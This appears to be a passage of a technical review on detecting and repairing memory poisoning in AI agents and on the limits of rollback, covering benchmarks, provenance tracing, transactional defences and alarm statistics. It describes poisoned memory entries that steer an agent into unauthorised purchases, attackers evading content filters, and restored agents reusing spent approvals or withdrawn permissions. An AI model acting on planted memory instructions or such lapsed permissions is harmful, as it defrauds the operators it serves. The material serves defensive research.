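Ordinary memory systems do not follow the links from a source to the items derived from it. Zhao and colleagues tested six such systems, including Mem0, Graphiti and A-MEM, and found that 69.8–94.3% of the affected items remained in use after the source had changed, and that 92.4–99.7% of later actions used outdated information. The tests covered routine deletions, corrections and tool changes, but the result also applies to attacks, since an operator who deletes a harmful entry would leave its copies behind.

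MemoRepair takes all affected items out of use before it starts rebuilding, so none remains in use if the graph is complete. Without this step, the repair took about half as long, but the agent could use every bad item during the repair.

MemoRepair does not rebuild everything, because some items are not worth the cost. It gives each item *i* a value *w*ᵢ and a cost *c*ᵢ, and chooses the set of items that maximises

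Σ (*w*ᵢ − *λc*ᵢ),

where *λ* sets how much cost matters. It can choose an item only if it also chooses every affected item needed to rebuild it. Suppose *λ* is 1 and the purchasing agent's summary has a value of 1 and a cost of 2, for a net value of −1. A reordering checklist that depends on the summary has a value of 4 and a cost of 1, for a net value of +3. Rebuilding the summary alone would be a waste, but rebuilding both gives +2, so the method rebuilds both.

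This selection recovered more than 90% as many items as trying to rebuild every one, at 57–76% of the cost. But neither approach rebuilt most of the affected items. MemoRepair returned between 5.1% and 45.1% of the items it classified as repairable, depending on the benchmark and the type of change. The figure was lowest for deletions in one benchmark, where many items needed the deleted source as an input. Tracing can therefore lose much useful memory, even if it loses less than a reset.

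The guarantee also weakens quickly when the graph is incomplete. With 1% of the arrows missing, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in use, and with 5% missing, 61.8% did. A missing arrow hides every item that the search could reach only through it. These results are close to what one would expect if finding each item depended on an unbroken chain of about 19 arrows, since 1 − 0.99¹⁹ is 17% and 1 − 0.95¹⁹ is 62%. The purchasing agent's summary is only a few arrows from the first bad version of the limit, so a small gap in the records would be less likely to hide it. The risk would be greater for an agent that has rewritten its own notes for months, because its chains would be longer.

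Rebuilt items also need testing before they return to use. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, a check of format alone passed 88.6% of faulty replacements, because faulty content can still be formatted normally, as in a summary with the wrong spending limit. A check of task performance passed 29.8%, and only the full set of checks caught every faulty replacement.

### Snapshots and tracing compared

*Selective Revocation and Replay*, an undated preprint by Uyar, gives the most direct comparison of the three repairs. Each test has four sessions. The agent reads a malicious file in the first and collects harmless information in the second. The repair is then applied, with the malicious file already identified. The third session checks whether the attack still works, and the fourth checks whether the agent remembers useful facts.

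Uyar used two kinds of memory. One stores separate notes that the agent retrieves when it needs them, and the other keeps a running summary. The table shows the results for attacks that used explicit instructions.

| Repair | Does the attack still work? | Useful facts kept | Model calls, separate notes | Model calls, running summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 0% | 8 | 8 |
| Delete the bad source | No | 0% | 8 | 8 |
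| Reset the whole memory | No | 0% | 8 | 8 |
| Delete everything derived from the source | No | 0% | 8 | 8 |
| Restore a snapshot and replay later sessions | No | 75% | 17 | 17 |
| Trace, delete and redo the affected writing steps | No | 75% | 9 | 17 |

The tests used eight calls even without a repair, so those calls presumably belong to the follow-up sessions. If so, restoring and replaying took nine calls, while tracing took one. The difference would grow with the number of harmless sessions since the snapshot, because a snapshot repair has to replay them all.

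Tracing kept useful facts only because the agent redid the affected writing steps. Deleting the derived entries without redoing those steps kept none of the useful facts. With running summaries, the method could not safely redo individual steps and restored the snapshot every time. This is probably because each summary builds on the previous one, so harmful and harmless information soon end up in the same text.

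The comparison in the table used fixed rules in place of a language model. Uyar also ran two of the tests on a real model, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, three times each. The attack kept working in all six runs without repair and stopped in all six with tracing, which also preserved the useful facts. These runs had no snapshot group, so the evidence for tracing's advantage over snapshots comes only from the rule-based version.

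Uyar proves that a traced repair removes all of the attack's influence under four conditions. All influence between sessions must pass through recorded items, the records must be complete, the operator must have identified every bad source, and the agent must produce the same output when it repeats a step with the same input. The last condition rarely holds exactly for language models, so a rebuilt note may differ from the original for reasons unrelated to the attack.

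### What PurgeBench measured

Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, proposes a common format for agent memories, in which each entry can carry a record of its source. He also built PurgeBench, a benchmark that tests how well a repair procedure cleans a memory. It adds 30 poisoned entries to a memory, in five classes that he calls direct, laundered, entangled, dormant and procedural. It then runs the repair and calculates

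recovery completeness = [2*EU* / (*E* + *U*)] × *R*.

*E* is the score for eradicating the poison, *U* for keeping useful memories, and *R* for preventing the poison from re-emerging. The part in square brackets is the harmonic mean of *E* and *U*. If *E* is 0.9, *U* is 0.8 and *R* is 0.5, the harmonic mean is 0.85, and *R* halves it to give a final score of about 0.42. A repair that initially works well can therefore still score poorly if the poison tends to come back.

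The harmonic mean is high only when *E* and *U* are both high. Wiping the memory gives an *E* of 1 and a *U* of 0, so it scores 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.5. Doing nothing also scores 0, because *E* is 0.

The best of the seven procedures that Munirathinam tested deletes every entry from an untrusted source. It scored 0.64 and eradicated all the classes except the entangled one. OWASP's Agent Memory Guard scored only 0.036. It checks content for the typical wording of injections and for leaked secrets, while PurgeBench's entries are plausible but false or harmful statements. The filters in MPBench also had trouble with attacks that looked like ordinary content.

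Munirathinam concludes that provenance and rollback are effective against this kind of poison, but he reports no score for restoring a snapshot. If snapshot restoration was among the seven procedures, it scored no higher than 0.64. PurgeBench provides some evidence for using provenance instead of content detectors, but very little about how either compares with restoring a snapshot.

In the entangled class, a harmful instruction sits inside an otherwise accurate entry from a trusted source. No automatic procedure removed any of these entries without also destroying useful memory. The purchasing agent's session 15 summary is similar because it could combine correct delivery times with the wrong spending limit. The recovery tool in memorywire sets aside trusted entries worded like instructions for a person to review. It hides these entries instead of erasing them, so the operator can restore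 any that turn out to be harmless.

Deleting by source has the same gap as granting authority by origin, because it would leave the limit note in place if a trusted employee's conversations had raised the limit. The score of 0.64 comes from a test in which most of the poison came from sources the operator already distrusted.

Munirathinam built both the memory format and the benchmark on which it did best, and he lists this as a limitation. The benchmark's code is public, so others can check the result, but 30 entries are too few to show how the procedures would rank on a different set of attacks.

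### Agents that clean their own memory

MemSecBench, a July 2026 benchmark from Chen and colleagues, has 310 cases drawn from office work, daily life, and code and science. It tracks the same harmful content from the agent's first exposure to it through its consequences and repair. Its 24 configurations combine two agents (OpenClaw and Hermes), four memory systems and three language models.

| Stage | Share of all cases | Share of the previous stage |
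|---|---|---|
| The agent writes to memory | 91.1% | n/a |
| The harmful content stays in memory | 84.2% | 92% |
| The agent retrieves it in a later task | 76.1% | 90% |
| The agent adopts it | 53.7% | 71% |
| It has the intended harmful effect | 50.3% | 94% |

The largest drop in attacks came at adoption, where almost three in ten of those remaining failed. Once the agent adopted the content, harm nearly always followed. OpenClaw stored harmful content in about 80% of MemSecBench cases, compared with 34.3% in MPBench. One likely reason is that some MemSecBench cases deliver the content in a user's own message, which MPBench rules out. Results also differed between language models.

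For the repair test, Chen and colleagues asked the agent to clean the memories that now held harmful content. They used the same neutral request in every case, without identifying the bad entry. A judge model then compared the memory before and after. The agent removed or neutralised the harmful content in 86.3% of cases, but kept all the required good memories in only 62.5%. It did both in 56.1%.

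In 30.2% of cases, the agent removed the harmful entry but also damaged useful memories. In only 6.4%, it preserved the useful memories but failed to remove the harmful entry. An operator who checked only whether the harmful entry was gone would consider the repair a success in 86.3% of cases and would miss the damage in about a third of those.

The test counts the loss of any good memory as a failure. If a case had five good memories and each survived 91% of the time, all five would survive in only 62% of cases. The typical repair may therefore have lost one of several good memories rather than most of them. Losing even one could still be serious if it recorded a customer's allergy or a supplier's correct bank details.

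The agent made a large difference to how well a memory system could be repaired. Averaged over memory systems and models, OpenClaw achieved both goals in 70% of cases and Hermes in 42%. With the same model, GPT-5.5, and the same memory system, A-MEM, OpenClaw achieved both in 93.3% of cases and Hermes in 24.0%.

Resistance to attack did not predict ease of repair either. When OpenClaw with DeepSeek-V4-Pro switched from its own memory files to A-MEM, the share of attacks that caused harm fell only from 59.0% to 56.5%, but the share of repairs that succeeded rose from 46.3% to 87.6%. An operator who compared the two memory systems by attack success alone would see almost no reason to prefer A-MEM.

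Chen and colleagues ran each case once per configuration. The judge agreed with two human annotators on 90.6% and 91.8% of 500 sampled labels. Its errors are small compared with the gap between the agent's success at removing the poison and its success at keeping the good memories. The agent had to find the harmful entry itself and choose how to remove it, so the result does not show how well an operator with a snapshot or a record of sources would do.

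### Redoing only the affected work

Repairing a memory does not correct an answer that the agent has already given. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, August 2026), by a different group from the one behind DART, presents a method that repairs both. The method records how the agent's memories, claims, plans, tool calls and answers depend on one another. After someone identifies a faulty memory, the method traces what depends on that memory and redoes only the steps that could affect the final answer.

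Before it discards an affected step, the method checks for independent support. It keeps a claim or plan if at least one of its sources is neither faulty nor affected. It also keeps a derived memory if any chain of sources leads back to a sound origin, such as a user's message. This prevents the method from discarding a conclusion because of a single bad source when other evidence supports it.

The rule is lenient because the unaffected source doesn't have to support the whole item. Wang and colleagues give the example of a plan that sets both a destination and a budget. The plan passes if it cites one unaffected source, even if that source covers only the destination. The purchasing agent's session 15 summary would also pass because it has unaffected sources for the delivery times, so the method would keep the whole summary, including the £1,244 limit.

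Wang and colleagues tested the method on 150 cases in shopping, travel and customer support, using GPT-4o. The faulty memories were poisoned, out of date, taken from another user or distorted by a summary. All methods received the faulty run and a list of the faulty memories. The table leaves out the sixth baseline, which repaired nothing and corrected no answers.

| Method | Answer corrected | Corrected answers that failed again | Corrected and stayed correct | Good memories kept | Model calls |
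|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 32.7% | 0% | 4.0 |
| Delete every memory the agent retrieved | 34.0% | 43.1% | 19.3% | 78.9% | 4.1 |
| Audit the memory and delete suspects | 32.0% | 29.2% | 22.7% | 98.0% | 10.4 |
| Trace and redo steps, leave memory alone | 60.7% | 34.1% | 40.0% | 99.7% | 4.7 |
| Let a language model plan the repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 68.0% | 100% | 9.8 |
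| Dependency-guided repair | 85.3% | 26.6% | 62.7% | 100% | 5.7 |
| Dependency-guided, redoing nearly every step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 78.0% | 100% | 24.0 |

Wang and colleagues tested whether each correction lasted by giving the user's last request to a fresh agent with the repaired memory. The column for answers that stayed correct combines their two published rates. By that measure, dependency-guided repair produced 94 lasting corrections and the language model's plan produced 102. A difference of eight cases in a single run is too small to show which is better, but it leaves little reason to prefer dependency-guided repair on this benchmark apart from its lower cost.

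Answers failed again in 19.7% of corrected cases even after a full reset had removed all faulty memory, so a repeated failure does not always mean that the poison survived. An agent with an empty memory may fail because it no longer has the information it needs. Dependency-guided repair was weakest on out-of-date memories, where 78.1% of the corrected answers failed again.

Redoing nearly every step gave the most lasting corrections but took four times as many model calls as the selective version. Making 24 calls to repair a payment rule would be worthwhile, but an operator repairing thousands of shopping preferences might accept more repeated failures to save money.

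The method did better on 50 cases adapted from another benchmark, most of which had two to four faulty memories. It corrected 68.0% of the answers, and 64% stayed correct. Tracing without memory repair achieved 52% by the same measure, and the language model's plan only 24%. Planning a repair by judgement may become harder as the number of faults grows, though the two sets also differ in subject and type of fault.

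These tests provide little evidence about copies in memory, which are the main reason to trace. In the main benchmark, the method examined 143 derived memories, judged that 141 had independent support, and set none aside. Nearly all of the memory repair therefore consisted of deleting entries that someone had already identified. Switching off the support check raised corrected answers slightly, from 85.3% to 88.0%, but lowered the share of good memories kept from 100% to 98.6%. An operator repairing spending rules would probably do better without the check.

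### Matching the repair to the damage

The right repair depends on how far the bad information has spread and on what the operator recorded before the attack.

| Damage | Suitable repair | What the operator must have kept |
|---|---|---|
| One bad entry that nothing else draws on | Delete it or restore its earlier version | The source, date and past versions of each entry |
| A bad entry that other entries draw on | Trace it, withdraw what depends on it and rebuild | Links from each entry to its sources, and the sources themselves |
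| A bad statement inside a useful entry | Have a person edit the entry | Past versions, and ideally a source for each statement |
| Many bad entries, a running summary or missing links | Restore a snapshot and replay the sound sessions | A snapshot from before the first harmful change, and logs of later sessions |
| A wrong decision that relied on a bad entry | Repair the memory, then redo the decision | A log of what the agent read, planned and did with its tools |

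For the purchasing agent, it would be best to restore only the limit note to its session 10 version, keep the other notes, and have a person read every summary the agent has written since session 11. This requires the note's version history and the summaries' dates, which is much less than a complete graph of the memory. If the agent had rewritten its notes many times, or if nobody knew which ones it had changed, restoring the whole session 10 snapshot would be safer, despite the lost notes.

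None of these repairs fixes a model already trained on the bad entries. Zhao and colleagues tested a skill stored in additional trained weights. Repairing only the stored memory barely changed the skill, which suppressed 12.5% of the material it should have forgotten, up from 8.7% before the repair. Retraining the skill as well raised this to 86.4%. A firm that trains models on its agents' notes should therefore record which notes it used in each training run.

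Operators cannot add most of these records afterwards. If the agent did not note which entries it used when it wrote the session 15 summary, operators would have to guess them from the summary's wording. Standards may eventually make such records more common. A draft architecture submitted in July 2026 to the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, would have memory systems keep versions, sources and a history of events in a form that others can audit. The draft has no official standing, and developers do not have to follow it.

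The records used to repair a memory need protection too. The memorywire software only adds lines to its audit log, but Munirathinam acknowledges that anyone who can write to the database file can delete or change those lines. An agent such as OpenClaw, which edits its own memory files, should not be able to edit the snapshots and logs an operator would use to repair them.

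## What rollback cannot undo and how it can cause harm itself

If a manager restores the purchasing agent's memory from session 10, the £500 limit comes back, but the supplier still has the £2,900 order. Rollback changes only the agent's own state, such as its memory, conversation and the files it works on. It does not reverse external effects such as orders, payments and sent messages. A restored agent may also have no record of what it did after the snapshot, so it may repeat those actions.

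### Which effects an operator can take back

External effects fall into three classes, according to what an operator can do about them afterwards.

| Class | Possible repair | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Put things back as they were | The agent changed a delivery date in the firm's calendar |
| Compensable | Take a second action that makes up for the first, often at a cost | The agent paid for goods, and the supplier refunds the price minus a fee |
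| Irreversible | Only limit further damage | The agent emailed a secret to an outsider |

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a holiday. It can get a refund on the flight and cancel the hotel for a fee, but it cannot unsend the confirmation email. If the flight booking fails after the email has gone out, the agent can only send a correction.

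The class depends on the circumstances as well as the action. The purchasing agent can cancel an order freely until the supplier ships it. An honest supplier will refund a mistaken payment, while a fraudster will not. A firm can replace a leaked password, which makes the stolen copy useless, but it cannot replace a customer's medical history. Even a reversible change can do harm while it lasts. For example, someone may act on the wrong delivery date before the operator corrects it.

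Few researchers have worked on undoing what agents do. *Always-On Agents*, a June 2026 survey, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it classified. That count covers restoring stored facts, compensating for half-finished tasks and undoing external effects, which the survey describes as the rarest of the three. It found no work that reported how often recovery succeeded after corruption or what resources it required. Later papers do report success rates for repairing memories and files.

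### Why a restored agent may repeat an action

A database recovering from a crash reads a log of completed changes and reapplies them exactly. Programs that use outside services also depend on exact repetition. For example, a payment program attaches a unique reference to each payment. If it has to resend a request after a crash, it uses the same reference, so the bank recognises the repeat and ignores it.

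After a restore, a language model writes the request from scratch and may choose a different reference or wording. Always picking the most probable token does not fully prevent this, because tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change the output.

Suppose the purchasing agent orders £400 of paper under the reference A17, and the connection fails before the agent can record the order. The operator restores the agent to a point just before the order. The agent orders the paper again, this time under the reference B52. The supplier sees two valid orders and charges £800.

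In March 2026, Zheng, Yang and colleagues tested this in *ACRFence* with the coding agent Claude Code, running on the model Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank that rejected repeated references. All ten runs with a restore produced a duplicate payment, and none of the ten runs without a restore did. Ten out of ten is compatible with a true rate as low as 69%. Every snapshot also came just before the payment, where a restore does the most harm, so the test does not show how often duplicates would occur in ordinary use.

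Zheng and colleagues surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found user reports or official warnings about the side effects of tool calls for all of them, including repeated charges and emails. None of the frameworks guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once.

### Permissions that come back

Zheng and colleagues propose two rules for any restore. The agent must not repeat an irreversible effect, and a credential that someone has already used must stay used.

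The second rule matters because a snapshot can contain an approval that the agent has used since the snapshot was taken. Restoring the snapshot gives the agent the approval back, with no memory of having used it. The approval may work again, depending on how the service checks it. In the tests, a service that checked only whether an approval was genuine accepted both attempts at reuse, while a service that also kept a list of used approvals rejected every attempt.

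*Always-On Agents* has a rule against silently expanding an agent's authority, which it also applies to restores. Suppose that in session 15 the manager barred the purchasing agent from using a certain supplier. The snapshot from session 10 predates the ban, so restoring it would let the agent buy from that supplier again. The operator therefore needs to keep a separate record of withdrawn permissions and withdraw them again after the restore. The survey found no benchmark that tests whether a restored agent retries an action after its permission for that action has lapsed.

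### How ACRFence would prevent repeats

ACRFence, Zheng and colleagues' proposed defence, sits between the agent and its tools and logs every irreversible action. After a restore, a second language model compares each new request with the log. It ignores details that normally vary, such as reference numbers and times, and checks those that show the agent's intent, such as the recipient and amount.

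If the new request means the same as a logged one, ACRFence returns the earlier reply instead of repeating the action. If the meaning differs, it blocks the request, shows the earlier record and requires an explicit decision to start a new branch of work. If the request relies on a credential that has already been used, it warns the agent before the call goes out. In the example with the paper, the agent would receive the supplier's original confirmation, and the firm would pay £400.

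Zheng and colleagues tested the failures but have not built the defence, so its error rate is unknown. The model comparing requests could mistake an intended second £400 order of paper for a repeat and return the old confirmation, leaving the firm waiting for an order that was never placed. It could also fail to recognise that two differently worded requests are for the same order, and let a duplicate through.

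For some actions, a simpler protection is to have ordinary software take the payment reference from something that does not change, such as the number of the approved purchase request. A restored agent would then send the same reference even if it worded the rest differently. This works only if the receiving service checks for repeated references, which banks often do and email servers generally do not.

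### Five ways a restore can go wrong

A restore combines information from different times, and duplicate payments are one of the failures this can cause. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, August 2026) sorts these failures into five classes. Wu, Li and colleagues ran 347 benchmark tasks on each of five systems that can restore agents, and restored a randomly chosen snapshot in each of the 1,735 executions.

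| What goes wrong | Example | Share of executions |
|---|---|---|
| The snapshot leaves out part of the agent's state | The agent remembers that a file passed a check, but the file is back to an unchecked version | 67.2% |
| Parts of the snapshot come from different moments | The conversation records a successful test, but the saved files predate the fix | 28.2% |
| The outside world has changed since the snapshot | The restored mailing list includes someone who has left the firm | 11.4% |
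| The agent or a tool produces a different result the second time | A repeated random check misses a fault that the first one found | 67.7% |
| The agent has lost the record of an external effect | The agent creates a second access key, and the first stays active without anyone tracking it | 2.3% |

Wu and colleagues counted a difference as relevant to security if it could make the task fail or change its outcome, so many of these failures are reliability faults rather than openings for an attacker. Still, they built attacks on a sample of 30 failures, and all 30 worked, though the attacks assumed that the agent was following a malicious skill.

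Lost records of external effects were rare mainly because few of the benchmark tasks had lasting effects on outside services. The 2.3% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often an agent that places orders all day would lose such records.

More complete snapshots prevented some of the failures. E2B saves an agent's whole working environment, including its files and running programs, and had neither of the first two classes of failure. Hermes and Cline can restore files without restoring the matching conversation, and their restored parts were inconsistent in 69% of executions for Hermes and 72% for Cline. Even with E2B, repeated work produced a relevantly different result in half of the executions. No snapshot of the agent can include the supplier's records.

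*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much harm a partial restore can do. Its system saves the agent's context and working files together, so an agent that gets stuck can return to an earlier point with a note about what it tried. On 82 long engineering tasks with GPT-5.4, the success rate rose from 62.2% to 87.8%.

When AgentRewind restored the context but not the files, the success rate fell to 43.9%, lower than for agents that never rolled back. The partially restored agents still had their notes from the failed attempt, but these evidently did not make up for the mismatch between context and files. AgentRewind cannot undo network requests or calls to outside services, so an agent that relies on those could face a similar mismatch even after a full restore.

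The notes could also weaken rollback as a defence against conditioning. The agent writes each note at the end of the attempt it is about to abandon. If an attacker has changed the agent's behaviour by then, the note could carry that influence past the restore. Zhuang and colleagues tested recovery from ordinary mistakes, so their results do not show whether this happens.

### Why saving at a different moment does not help

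Changing when an agent saves its progress, which an operator might do to avoid duplicate actions, may not make recovery reliable. Wu and colleagues tested saving before and after the action on 96 tasks involving payments, messages and changes to resources, with a failure between the action and the save. Recovery went wrong in 90 cases when the agent acted first and in 93 when it saved first.

If an agent makes a payment before recording it, a failure between the two steps can leave a payment that the agent has no record of, so it pays again. If it records the payment first, a failure can leave a record of a payment that never happened, so the agent skips it. Wu and colleagues conclude that agents need a safeguard outside the snapshot, such as a lasting log of effects, references that the receiving service recognises, or transactions that tie the record to the action.

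Wu and colleagues also recommend saving exact dates, names and versions. In the executions they examined, they found 1,357 expressions whose meaning depended on the circumstances, and "now" was the most common. If an agent saves "approved as of now" and the operator restores the agent a month later, it may take "now" to mean the date of the restoration. Recording the required steps and the conditions for success would also leave less room for the agent to act differently the second time. Wu and colleagues did not build or test these protections.

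### Holding effects back until the work is finished

A transaction is a group of actions that should all take effect together or not at all. In a transactional design for agents, the system delays actions it cannot undo and compensates for the others if something fails.

Atomix does this by wrapping each tool in a small piece of software that labels the class of each action. Reversible and compensable actions run immediately, and if the transaction fails, Atomix compensates for them in reverse order. It queues irreversible actions and notifies the agent that they are queued. Atomix releases them only when the whole transaction is complete and all earlier work on the same resources has finished. The holiday agent would book the flight, hotel and car immediately, but the confirmation email would be sent only after all three bookings had succeeded.

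Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with 500 emails that should not have been sent, for example because a tool had failed or the agent had chosen another plan.

| Method | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensate afterwards | 400 |
| Restore a snapshot and retry | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the email in the wrong class | 300 |

Every method delivered all 500 valid emails in a separate test. Like Atomix, two established transaction methods sent no invalid emails once the researchers had set them up for email, so the benefit comes from holding the message back, which is not unique to Atomix. Mohammadi and colleagues argue that their design takes less work to set up because it needs 17 lines of code per tool instead of 30 or 50.

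Restoring a snapshot did about as well as Atomix at finishing tasks. When each tool call had a 30% chance of failing, Atomix cleanly completed 17 of 30 customer-service tasks and the snapshot method completed 16. The two methods differed when an action was irreversible.

Atomix cannot guarantee that two irreversible actions happen together. If it releases an email and the accompanying payment then fails, it cannot recall the email. Much also depends on the person who classifies each tool, as the bottom row of the table shows. Atomix checks whether a transaction is complete, but not whether its contents are sensible, unless the operator adds a check for that.

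*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026; a different Chen from the one behind MemSecBench) includes such a check. The agent makes its local changes on a copy and places outgoing actions in an outbox, while the system records which information each result came from. At the end of the task, the system compares the whole set of actions with the user's intent, the agent's permissions and the operator's policy, and then releases or cancels them.

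Cordon can catch harm that no single action reveals. An agent investigating a fault might read a log that contains a secret key, summarise the log and prepare a message to colleagues. Each step is normal, but the message could disclose the key. Cordon can trace the message back to the log and stop it before it is sent, which is the only full remedy when a secret is involved.

On 45 risky tasks, an unprotected agent broke the policy every time. Cordon stopped all 45 violations, while versions of existing defences stopped 14, missed 26 and noticed 5 only after the effect had occurred. Chen and colleagues designed the tasks around the kinds of risk that Cordon's rules address, so Cordon would probably do less well on unfamiliar attacks. Because all the tasks were risky, they don't measure how often Cordon would block harmless work. On two standard benchmarks of ordinary tasks, the agent's accuracy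 stayed about the same with Cordon.

After a crash, Cordon resends an outgoing action only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed. Otherwise, someone has to review the case. This follows the first of the two rules in *ACRFence*.

### Whether rollback gives false assurance

An operator who believes mistakes are easy to undo may supervise an agent less closely, and could end up worse off than one who had no rollback and personally approved every large payment. The duplicate payments, the partial restores and the 200 invalid emails all support this objection to rollback.

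Supporters of rollback can reply that these failures come from using it alone. If a separate log records every external effect, the restored agent can learn what it has already done. If irreversible actions wait until the system has checked the task, there is less to undo. The results for Atomix and Cordon support delaying irreversible actions, but there is less evidence for the log because nobody has yet tested ACRFence.

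The reply is weaker for a conditioning campaign, because nothing appears to fail. The purchasing agent's £2,900 order is consistent with its altered note, so Atomix would release it unless a check were added. Cordon would stop it only if the £500 limit were part of a policy stored outside the agent's memory.

Holding the order until the end of the task would not help either, because the manager discovers the problem later. A longer delay would help only if someone found the altered note before the delay ended, and the first harmful edit was already ten sessions old when the agent placed the order. Holding every purchase for weeks would make the agent useless for most firms.

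A log of effects is more useful here because it still helps when the problem is discovered late. The manager could use it to list every order over £500 since session 11, cancel those that have not shipped and ask for refunds on the others. A restore must leave this log intact.

The objection is therefore right about rollback used alone. Combined with a log and delayed actions, rollback is a reasonable protection against crashes and violations of rules that the operator stores outside the agent. For harm that builds up slowly, this combination can stop the agent from doing more damage, but the operator still has to repair the earlier effects one by one.

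### Tests that would decide

Researchers could start by repeating the 96 tasks from *Safe to Resume?* with stable references, with a log of effects, and with both. Recovery originally went wrong in more than 90% of these tasks under either order of saving. If the failures nearly disappeared, that would support the reply. The tests should also include genuine repeat orders, to measure how often a defence such as ACRFence suppresses an action that the user wants.

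A second test would use an agent that has already placed orders and sent messages, and whose memory an attacker has altered over many sessions. One group of operators would restore a snapshot, and a second would restore it with a log of effects. A third would have both the snapshot and the log, as well as a system that had held back irreversible actions before the restore. A fourth would correct the memory by hand without restoring a snapshot. The researchers would count the harmful effects that remained and the actions the agent repeated or skipped, and measure the money and working time lost.

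*Always-On Agents* recommends measuring how often recovery succeeds, how much state it loses and what resources it uses after faults that include poisoned memory, half-completed writes and retries of actions whose permission has lapsed. An agent that recovers its memory perfectly but then uses a withdrawn permission should count as having failed.

These tests need many runs, because duplicate payments and leaked secrets can be serious even when rare. To show with 95% confidence that a defence allows duplicates in fewer than 1% of restores, researchers would need about 300 runs with no duplicates.

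## When to roll back and how far

An alarm helps only if someone acts on it while a clean copy of the memory still exists. Suppose the purchasing agent's operator saves a snapshot after every session and keeps the latest seven. In the invented campaign, a running total of changes to the limit, kept across sessions, triggers the alarm in session 17. The operator then has the snapshots from sessions 10 to 16, and the oldest has the correct £500 limit. If nobody acts before session 17 ends, a new snapshot replaces that one, and the oldest one left has a £600 limit.

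Restoring the memory at every alarm would avoid this loss, but most alarms are likely to be false.

### How many alarms are real

Corll's detector, which adds up suspicious wording over a conversation, caught 90.8% of attacks and flagged 1.20% of harmless conversations. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is an attack. In 10,000 conversations, the expected numbers of alarms are

real: 0.908 × 1 = 0.908

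false: 0.0120 × 9,999 ≈ 120.

If one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, about one alarm in 133 is real. In Corll's test, 81.5% of alarms were real because attacks were far more common, at about one conversation in 18. The one-in-10,000 rate is an assumption, since there is no reliable figure for how common attacks are among agents in use.

If a needless restoration costs *C* in lost notes and repeated work, and a justified one prevents a loss of *H*, restoring at every alarm pays only if

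*H* > 132 × *C*.

For the £2,900 order, restoration is worthwhile only if a needless one would cost less than about £22. The ten sessions of new prices and delivery addresses that it would erase are probably worth more than that. Restoration also brings risks, such as the duplicate payments that Zheng and colleagues found. An attacker could also set off the alarm on purpose to restore a memory from before the manager barred a supplier.

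Corll designed the detector to block requests, so a false alarm means that one of a user's messages is refused. The same error rate is much harder to accept when each false alarm erases part of a memory. With 20 conversations a day, the purchasing agent would lose notes to a false alarm about every four days.

Small tests cannot show that a detector is good enough for automatic restoration. Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) report that *AIR*, their system for detecting and repairing incidents while an agent works, raised no false alarms in 85 safe tasks. That result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.5%, almost three times the rate of Corll's detector.

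### What a second signal adds

Suppose a second detector flags 80% of attacks and 1% of harmless conversations, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first detector's. If the operator acts only when both detectors flag a conversation, 10,000 conversations produce about 0.73 real alarms and 1.2 false ones. The share of alarms that are real rises from 0.75% to 38%.

| Attacks among conversations | Alarms that are real, first detector | Alarms that are real, both detectors |
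|---|---|---|
| 1 in 18 | 81.5% | 99.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.0% | 86% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.75% | 38% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.08% | 5.7% |

If both detectors must raise an alarm before a restoration, then at a rate of one attack in 10,000, a justified restoration has to prevent only about 1.7 times the harm a needless one causes for the policy to be worthwhile. But requiring both alarms catches 73% of attacks instead of 91%, so a single alarm should still trigger some less disruptive response.

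The improvement depends on the detectors making different mistakes, as with a vote among several auditors. If both react to role play, the second might flag 20% of the harmless conversations that the first has already flagged. There would then be 24 false alarms, and only one alarm in 34 would be real. A second language model reading the same conversation is therefore a weak choice for the second detector. Comparing the spending limit with the last approved version is better, because it uses evidence from the memory instead of the wording of the chat.

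### How long to keep snapshots

If the manager notices the problem only when the £2,900 order goes through in session 21, the seven remaining snapshots come from sessions 14 to 20. The oldest already has a limit of about £1,037, so no clean copy remains.

Dwell time is the time between the first harmful change and its discovery, here the ten sessions from session 11 to session 21. The last clean snapshot is from session 10, so the operator needed to keep 11 snapshots. More generally, the operator should keep snapshots for at least

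longest plausible dwell time + time between snapshots + time to respond.

The time between snapshots matters because the last clean snapshot may be almost a full interval older than the first harmful change. Response time also matters, since old snapshots keep expiring while people investigate. An operator can prevent this by having any alarm stop snapshot deletion, which only takes extra storage and so is practical even when most alarms are false.

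A patient attacker can outlast any fixed period, so the operator should also permanently keep a signed baseline, a copy of the approved rules with a cryptographic signature that reveals any later changes. For the purchasing agent, the baseline would hold the £500 limit and the list of approved suppliers. It would not recover the agent's other notes, but checking against it would expose the campaign in session 12, while a clean snapshot was still available.

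Snapshots also have to be stored where the agent cannot alter them. Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, tested agents that had been tricked into damaging their own files. Backups that the agents could not alter restored every corrupted file. The tests used single changes, although the paper also mentions attacks made of many small writes over a long period. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recommends keeping at least one recovery copy offline or under separate administration.

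### What ordinary intrusions can tell an operator

No known study measures how long harmful changes to agents' memories go unnoticed. The nearest figures come from break-ins to computer networks. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median dwell time, the time an intruder goes undetected, rose from 11 to 14 days in cases investigated by the security company Mandiant. For espionage it was 122 days. One backdoor stayed in place for nearly 400 days, while many firms keep logs for only 90.

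A median is a poor basis for a retention period because about half of cases last longer. An operator who kept snapshots for 90 days would have no clean copy in more than half of cases like the espionage ones.

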